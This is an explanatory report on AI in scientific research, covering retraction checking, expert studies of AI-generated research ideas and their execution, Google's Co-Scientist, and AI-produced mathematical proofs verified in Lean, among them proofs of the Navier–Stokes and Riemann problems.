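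An agent that can search could look up each paper it cites in the Retraction Watch Database, which lists more than 55,000 retractions, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. This takes little effort, but the agent has to repeat it after the summary is finished. People often fail to check too. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found a published review that cited 13 retracted articles from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

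An overturned result is harder to catch, because a study that later research contradicts usually stays in the literature without any warning. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system that could help. Its AI agents maintain a meta-analysis of how well people work with AI by searching for new studies on a schedule, deciding which ones qualify and recalculating the results. By October 2026 the meta-analysis covered 420 papers. The developers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so they do not know exactly how many errors the agents make.

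A self-updating review has to recheck the studies it already includes, because adding new studies is not enough if an old one is fraudulent. Suppose four studies of equal size estimate the effect of longer sentences as 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 0.30. Adding a fifth study of the same size that finds 0.1 lowers the average only to 0.26. If the first study's data were fabricated, removing it from the original four lowers their average to 0.13.

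A direct test would give an agent its own earlier summary, add a retraction notice or a failed replication to the papers it can search, and ask the original question again. It could be scored like the memory benchmark Memora, which penalises answers that repeat outdated facts. A harder version would check whether the agent warned the author without being prompted. None of the evaluations described here includes either test. In the meantime, recording in the summary which studies each conclusion depends on would help the author see which conclusions to reconsider after a retraction.

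## New research ideas, judged before and after they are tried

Once the author knows what others have found about prisons, she may want to include ideas of her own in her eleventh book. A language model can suggest a hundred ideas in a few minutes, but checking whether any of them is new takes much longer, and checking whether one is right can take months.

### What counts as a new idea

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished psychological from historical creativity. An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, and historically new if nobody has had it before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is creative only in the psychological sense.

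For a language model, the nearest equivalent to psychological novelty is an idea that was in neither its training data nor its context window. Outsiders can seldom check this, because companies rarely publish their training data. Historical novelty is also hard to establish, because an earlier version of the idea may exist in an obscure journal or under another name. Researchers therefore usually ask experts whether an idea looks new. The answer depends on what those experts have read, so an idea they judge new may not be new to the field, and even one that is may be wrong or useless.

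Suppose an AI assistant suggests that the certainty of being caught deters burglars more than the length of the prison sentence. Much research supports this. Cesare Beccaria made the argument in 1764, and a large model's training data will contain it many times, so the idea is not new to the field or the model. It is still useful, and new to a reader who knows little about crime.

### Experts' ratings of untested ideas

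For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling language. Of these, 49 wrote one research idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas.

All the ideas were about prompting, or how to word instructions to a language model, and each addressed one of seven topics, such as social bias or factual accuracy. Every human idea had an AI counterpart on the same topic. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones did no better than guessing.

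The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it retrieved relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and expanded the rest into proposals. It then ranked the proposals in a five-round tournament, comparing two at a time.

The reviewers compared three groups of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the agent's top-ranked ideas, and ideas that one of the researchers had picked by hand from the agent's output. The third group shows how good the AI ideas could look with human help in selecting the better ones. Only 17 of the hand-picked ideas were also among the agent's top-ranked ideas. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where any idea came from.

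| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the agent | AI ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher on novelty, a little under half the standard deviation of the individual scores. This difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues analysed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

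The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent therefore beat experts' ordinary ideas on novelty, which is easier than beating their best ones.

Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and found that the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The comparable figures for finished papers at two machine-learning conferences were 66% and 72%. An average over 49 ideas can still be informative despite this disagreement, but the score of a single idea means little.

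### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a follow-up in which 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first study. The researchers chose their preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without learning its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

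| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The main result is how much further the AI ideas fell:

extra fall = (AI before − AI after) − (human before − human after)

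The extra fall in effectiveness was (6.00 − 4.12) − (4.83 − 4.78) = 1.83 points. It was 1.84 for excitement, 1.35 for the overall score and 1.04 for novelty. All four figures were statistically significant.

The AI ideas therefore seemed better before they were tested than after. Experts reviewing the untested proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the trials, almost all the reviewers considered the actual results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

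In the follow-up, the AI ideas had lower final scores than the human ones on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, chance could explain the differences. The follow-up therefore does not show that the AI ideas ended up worse. Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes the differences statistically significant on every measure in the table except novelty, but each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project are not independent.

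The extra fall in the AI ideas' scores may also be smaller than it looks, because the AI ideas that researchers tried had started with unusually high scores. Their expected effectiveness averaged 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas that researchers tried had started a little low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. If these differences were luck, a second set of reviewers would have scored the two groups closer together even without any experiments. Measured from the averages in the first study, the extra fall in effectiveness is about 1.0 point instead of 1.8.

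Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although the researchers with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other group. In six projects, the researchers replaced the human evaluation in the AI proposal with automatic grading to save time and money, but leaving out those projects did not change the conclusions.

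Scores before the trials mostly had only a weak relationship with scores afterwards, and for AI ideas, the relationship between excitement scores was moderately negative. This is a problem for any plan to generate thousands of ideas and have experts choose the best. The agent had about 200 distinct ideas per topic. Trying all of them, at 103 hours each, would take more than 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

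### Evidence from newer models

The AI ideas in both studies date from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations behind the leading models of December 2026. Prompting research is also unusually cheap and quick. The results are therefore weak evidence about what current models would propose in fields such as criminology or chemistry. Nobody appears to have published a repeat in which people carry out ideas from a 2026 model.

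Some researchers have used software instead of people to test ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns hundreds of AI ideas into code and runs the experiments in parallel. The ideas concerned two problems that require a lot of computing, the initial training of language models and their further training afterwards. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, the system ran over 90% of the ideas about initial training. Most of these ideas were therefore specific enough to try, but this doesn't show that they were good. If trials took few resources, it would be less important to predict which ideas will work, at least in fields where a computer can run the experiment.

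*IdeaTaste* compares AI proposals with papers published in 2026. In a blind review with newer models, eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals from six models and 96 of the papers on a scale from 0 to 100. The proposals averaged 58 for presentation, and the papers averaged 63. The gap was much wider for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the six models, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

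AI ideas got the higher ratings in 2024, but this time they were compared with much stronger human work. The researchers behind the papers knew how their experiments had turned out and could drop the ideas that failed, while the writers in the first study had spent 5.5 hours on an untested proposal. The reviewers also correctly identified AI proposals 86% of the time, so any prejudice against AI could have lowered the scores. Most of the six models were small or cheap, so the leading models might do better.

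### Ideas that turn out to be old

The reviewers in these studies judged whether ideas seemed new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with the software from the 2024 study, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes up the results.

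The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied to ask whether they agreed. These researchers confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including cases where the researchers could not be reached, the total was 18, or 36%.

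Two of the four published examples from the 2024 study were among the confirmed cases. One of them, a proposal for measuring a model's uncertainty, matched a 2023 paper step by step, but with the term "weighted adjacency matrix" changed to "resonance graph". Changes like this make copying hard to find with a keyword search.

To catch copying, the agent searched an academic database for similar papers and discarded a proposal if it found a close match, but this removed only about 1% of proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copying 89% of the time when it received the proposal and its source together, but only 51% when it had to search for the source. Neither the literature system OpenScholar nor the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin caught any of the 36 disguised papers they were tested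 on.

Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that experts who expect plagiarism may see it where it isn't, which is one of the study's main weaknesses. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's score by two points or more. The confirmed figure of 24% takes these corrections into account. But the experts did not check any human proposals in the same way. Human researchers also reinvent existing methods, and without knowing how often, nobody can say whether AI does it more.

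"Plagiarism" may also be the wrong word. A close match shows that the idea already existed, but not that the model took it from that source. The model could have put the same method together from more general knowledge. The distinction matters for deciding who deserves blame, but an author who wants to present an idea as her own discovery would have to look for earlier versions either way.

These findings do not invalidate the higher novelty scores from the 2024 study. In 80 of that study's 298 reviews, the reviewers linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. But they spent only about half an hour on each review, and the confirmed cases show that experts can miss a close match when they aren't looking for one.

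### Sameness across many ideas

A model could give everyone who asks the same good new idea. Si and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, when only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas a model generated for each topic were distinct. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, although the prompt included the titles of all previous ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied the kinds of ideas that models produce. They used a language model to extract the main idea from each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and to identify four to eight earlier works behind it. Nine models each received the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by seven kinds of motivation and seven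 kinds of method.

The most common motivation for the AI ideas was a need to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence. This motivated 47% to 64% of AI ideas, depending on the model, and 12% of human ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of AI ideas and 5% of human ideas. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that others had treated together.

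Chen and colleagues measured variety with normalised entropy. If p(i) is the share of ideas with the i-th kind of motivation, then

H = −[p(1) log₂ p(1) + … + p(7) log₂ p(7)] / log₂ 7

H is 1 if all seven kinds are equally common and 0 if every idea is of the same kind. Human ideas scored 0.93, and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

Turning on extended reasoning made the problem worse. The share of ideas about connecting things rose from 50% to 71% for the small model Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not bring their ideas closer to the human ones either.

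The task may explain part of the difference. The models had to find research gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages connecting those papers, though Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts. The human researchers could also draw on more, including failed experiments and conversations with colleagues. For example, a scientist who has spent a year with a faulty instrument may suggest replacing it. The models' ideas were similar to one another but not necessarily vague. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers on a measure of how precisely an idea identified the obstacle to progress.

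*IdeaTaste* shows in more detail where AI and human ideas diverge. In one field, AI agents that could see each other's proposals covered most of the problems and most of the methods that human researchers chose, but only about half of their combinations of problem and method. Proposals that addressed the same problem as a human paper often solved it differently. For example, one paper and one AI proposal were both about adapting a model that predicts how an environment will change, so that it handles new conditions without losing old abilities. The human researchers trained a small set of added weights, while the AI proposal was to leave the weights unchanged and retrieve stored observations. Another proposal from the same AI model used the human approach. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals brought the AI models only slightly closer to the human papers.

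The blind reviewers mostly did not see unusual ideas as opportunities that researchers had overlooked. On expected success, they scored proposals that resembled a 2026 paper 15 points below the papers, and proposals that resembled none 26 points below. These scores are predictions about untested ideas, though, and such predictions did badly in the follow-up study.

The similarity of an AI assistant's ideas matters less to one author than to a whole field. An author who gets a good idea about prisons from the assistant loses little even if it would give a thousand others the same idea, unless one of them publishes first. But if most researchers in a field consult the same few models, the field could neglect whole types of research.

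### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished result

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, then revise the best ones. Its best-known success concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance between bacteria. The cf-PICIs build their own protein shells, but to enter a bacterium they also need tails, which they take from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how cf-PICIs reach so many different species.

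When Google offered a trial of the system, Penadés gave it that question because his team already had an unpublished answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's: cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria. The system had taken two days to produce it. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

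People disagree about how much of the answer was already in print. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that the hypothesis had not been published. But the team had published a paper in 2023 on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails, and the system had received it. Fanatical Futurist (2025) concludes that the system had everything it needed to find the answer and did not come up with an entirely new idea. In the same article, Penadés says that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and that the system put them together.

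These accounts are compatible. In 2023, the researchers thought that cf-PICIs could use tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up tails floating outside cells, which explains how they reach other species. The system had to take that last step, which was much smaller than solving the whole problem from scratch but not trivial. The other AI systems that Penadés's team tried did not find the answer, and some failed even when given the paper describing it.

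The trial supports a saving of perhaps a year for Penadés's team, although Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved them years. The 2023 paper came out of the team's own research, the trial took place in 2024, and nobody has shown that the system could have found the answer without that paper. The team would still have had to do the experiments to confirm the hypothesis.

The case is good evidence of psychological novelty, because the complete hypothesis was in neither the training data nor the prompt, as far as anyone can tell. It was not historically new, but because Penadés's team had thought of it first, researchers could tell that it was right without waiting years for experiments. However, this is only one question, and people who already knew the answer chose and worded it.

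In a second case, Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. Google DeepMind reports that neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted the growth of new liver cells.

The sample is very small. If exactly two of the five drugs were going to work and the picks had been assigned at random, Co-Scientist's three would have included both 30% of the time. The novelty of its suggestions is also in doubt. In Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, Steven O'Reilly says there was "nothing new" about the system's drugs for liver fibrosis. A suggestion doesn't have to be new to help patients, but novelty matters for the forecast that AI will have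 ideas nobody has had before.

Google DeepMind acknowledges a tension between grounding hypotheses in the literature and making them new. Agents tuned for caution tend towards what is already known, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. It also argues that AI has made hypotheses easy to generate, but testing them remains slow because cells still need time to grow.

### AI systems that report their own findings

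Some systems analyse data as well as suggest ideas. *When AI Does Science* (2025) describes an independent audit of several claims that one such system, Kosmos, produced about how cells respond to radiation. One claim was that the normal activity of two genes predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond. The auditors compared these genes with randomly chosen ones. They also compared a set of 12 genes, meant to predict patients' outcomes, with thousands of random sets of 12.

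Such comparisons are necessary because a system that searches thousands of genes will find impressive patterns by chance. If it tests 20,000 genes unrelated to radiation, about 20 will still show a relationship so strong that chance would produce it only once in a thousand tests. The auditors concluded that relying on AI for hypotheses has both promise and pitfalls. They tested the claims on existing data, so even those that held up would need new experiments.

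Other systems write complete papers, and reviewers have accepted at least one. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* describes this as a turning point that could speed up discovery or bury it under mediocre work. In a 2025 trial, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by a later version of The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as planned.

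One acceptance out of three shows that an AI system can write a paper that some reviewers find good enough. But workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference, and reviewers seldom have time to repeat experiments or search for every source. The developers of the original AI Scientist chose ten of its papers to show what the system could do. Gupta and Pruthi's experts, who were searching for sources, traced three of the ten to earlier work, whose authors agreed with the experts.

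## Solved mathematical problems as evidence of new ideas

Experts who rate a research idea can be wrong about whether it is new and whether it works. Both risks are smaller in mathematics. An open problem has no published solution, so an AI system cannot solve it by repeating one. If the solution is a proof, a computer can often check it within days, while testing an idea about prisons might require years of data.

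In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. These solutions do not by themselves show that the systems had new ideas, because a proof can be new even if every method in it is old.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but Lean needs all of them. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. Given a = k + k and b = m + m, the proof has to supply a number r for which a + b = r + r. The right choice is r = k + m, because

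a + b = (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m)

The last step uses the rules for reordering and regrouping sums, which Lean's library already contains. If the proof gave r = k instead, Lean would reject the proof.

A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The kernel follows fixed rules, so a false argument cannot pass by sounding convincing.

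But the kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the Lean code proves a weak kind of existence that the official statement of the problem excludes. This was less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that people had already written a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that the new proof's theorem matched that statement.

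The kernel also doesn't check the paper that comes with the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow differs from its written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions.

### What AI systems did and what people did

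The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, an OpenAI system proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, as the company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

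About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at a cost of roughly $6 million to $10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents and decided to start the work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved.

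Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to an answer. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had worked on the problem for almost a year with help from AI tools, including OpenAI's, and had a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI learned of their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

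*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. 3SUM is the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Researchers had assumed that the exponents in the running times, n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, could not be lowered. The new methods take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

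An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The practical gain is tiny, since the lower exponent would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, all else being equal. But researchers had used both assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer work.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from mathematicians' best estimate. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. He steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge wrote that by the end Claude had "far outpaced" him.

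The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it after running it through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

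### What the failures add

OpenAI's release of 6 October is the best evidence of how often a model succeeds, because the company disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, and the model had received about 4,000 problems:

372 / 4,000 ≈ 9%

This is only a rough success rate, since some families contain progress on a problem rather than a full solution. The model produced nothing worth publishing on about ten problems in eleven. Looking only at the 372 results, many of which mathematicians had wanted for decades, could therefore give an exaggerated impression of what it can solve.

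The failures also add to the computing needed for each success. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If failed attempts took equally long, each success would require about 32 hours in total, which is still very little for an open problem. The success rate might also rise with more effort, since the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents.

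OpenAI has not published the list of problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked for it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The list would be particularly useful for judging whether the model has new ideas. If the model solved the problems that yield to known methods and failed on those that seem to need a new concept, the 372 successes would be much weaker evidence of originality.

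About 42% of the main results came with Lean code. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, counts papers instead and puts the share at about 45%. That leaves roughly 400 papers without a computer check, including the three that OpenAI withdrew within a day because of a sign error. The company also revised 14 other papers, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The 17 withdrawn or revised papers make up 2.4% of the release. The share of papers with errors could be higher, because specialists need time to read them.

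The results also vary in importance. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. But *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking.

For most of these problems, people did little more than choose and word them. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model. The exceptions include the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, for which people edited the write-up.

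### From a proof to a new idea

The argument that these results show AI having new ideas has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The problem was open.
2. An AI system solved it with little human help.
3. Solving it required an idea that was not in the literature.
4. Therefore, AI systems can have new ideas.

The first premise is true of all these problems, though "open" means only that nobody had published a solution. If OpenAI's agents did have access to Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, the Navier–Stokes proof would be weaker evidence. The second premise is strongest for the October manuscripts and weakest for the Riemann hypothesis, where an expert guided the work for weeks. But one new idea of Claude's own would be enough to support the conclusion, even if Claude did not do everything.

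The third premise is the hardest to establish. A problem may stay open for decades because it needs a new idea, or because nobody has been patient enough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's work, credits its success to "superhuman levels of patience" and wide technical knowledge, in remarks quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it and tried to prove it, so they spent less time looking for a counterexample.

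The Riemann hypothesis is a better test, because mathematicians had said in advance that proving it would need something new. In March 2026, Terence Tao said he was "pretty sure" that a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Alpöge's note, which Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, describes the proof as a descendant of an older argument by Stepanov. That argument proves a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It limits the number of solutions to an equation, N, by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but M times over. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at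 most d zeros, counted this way, so

N × M ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d / M

The larger M is compared with d, the tighter the limit. Mathematicians check how many times over a polynomial is zero at a point by taking its derivatives. But whole numbers don't have derivatives, so the method has no obvious counterpart for primes.

Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested replacing M using theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would play the role of one repeated zero. For primes up to X, there would be a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

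Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both in the literature, but the idea of replacing repeated zeros with a long chain of lifts apparently was not. Other mathematicians are more cautious about the proof as a whole. In *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times), Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that at first glance the new proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. He saw in the earlier proof many things that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of the new proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Buzzard, who helped verify it, says that mathematicians know it is correct but do not yet know what the proof is.

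The third premise therefore depends on what counts as an idea. If a new and fruitful combination of known methods counts, the premise is very probably true of the Riemann proof, and Keating's description suggests that it is also true of the quasi-Riemann proof. People usually apply this standard to one another. Tao's remark allows for a new connection, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would instantly receive a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If an idea has to be a new concept, as negative numbers once were, nobody can say yet whether the premise is true.

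A new idea in a proof is also of limited use until someone can find it. Maynard told NPR that mathematicians had struggled to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes. The Riemann proof is far longer, and Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### Choosing problems worth solving

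People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Riemann's question led to more than a century and a half of mathematics, but it was clear how good the question was only after others had worked on it. Nobody can judge a question that a model asked last month in the same way. Writing about the October release, Zvi says it is not yet possible to show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he expects that to change fairly soon.

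There is some evidence that models can find questions for themselves. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October papers, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond to Scientific American's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, a system that chooses its own questions can favour ones it can answer, which is easier than finding a question that matters.

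Anthropic reports a clearer example. Before the successful proof, its staff had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different new result along the way, offered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it. Good researchers also notice when a failed attempt has produced something worth publishing. But a person had posed the question that led to the result, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then worked out how the result related to earlier research.

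### Ideas that no computer can check

The writer of the ten books wants new ideas about prisons, which no proof-checking kernel can verify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If this is right, the Riemann proof gives her little reason to expect good ideas about prisons from AI.

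One reason to expect such a gap is that developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, adjusting its weights to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as part of the explanation for AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Developers have no similar supply of reliable grades for original ideas about punishment.

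A checker also helps after training, by picking out the successes when most attempts fail. If a model gave the author 4,000 ideas about prisons and 360 of them (9%) were good, she would have to find the good ones herself, without a checker and with little help from experts' ratings.

The best argument against a sharp divide is that much of the work on a long proof is also open-ended. The kernel can confirm a finished step, but it could not show in the second week whether theta lifts were a promising approach. Claude had to make useful suggestions before anyone knew where they would lead. The October release also supports this argument, since most of its papers had no Lean code and specialists have so far found few serious errors in them. However, a model could learn this kind of judgement from many checked proofs and still lack it in criminology.

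Human judgement can also be a check, though it is slower and less reliable. Readers preferred fine-tuned models' passages to those of trained writers, and experts often preferred a literature agent's answers to those of their colleagues. A computer can't verify the answer in either task, but people can judge in a few minutes whether they like a passage. Finding out whether an idea about prisons is right may take years.

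Another reason for caution is that people have been confidently wrong about what would be hard for AI. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Many people then expected mathematics to be among the last fields AI would transform. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof to take years.

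The gap probably exists, but it seems to depend on how quickly and easily someone can check an idea, rather than on a fixed boundary between mathematics and everything else. The author can therefore ask for ideas with checkable consequences. For example, if the certainty of being caught deters burglars more than the length of the sentence, burglary should fall where police start catching more burglars, even if sentences stay the same. A criminologist could test that against existing records, though the author couldn't use data to determine whether the question deserved a chapter.

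## How forecasts of AI authorship and discovery are worded and settled

Suppose one person bets that AI will write a best-selling novel by 2030, and another bets that it won't. In 2029 a novel reaches the best-seller list. A language model drafted it, and an editor rewrote a third of it. The two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about who won. To prevent such disputes, forecasters write resolution criteria, the conditions under which a forecast counts as true or false.

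### One question asked since 2016

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first, from 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked 27 researchers when it would be feasible for AI to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New York ...". "Feasible" meant that a leading lab could do it within a year if it wanted to.

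The combined forecast gave the ability a 50% chance of arriving within 33 years, by 2049. An earlier arrival would not by itself prove the researchers wrong, because as a group they thought it as likely as a later one.

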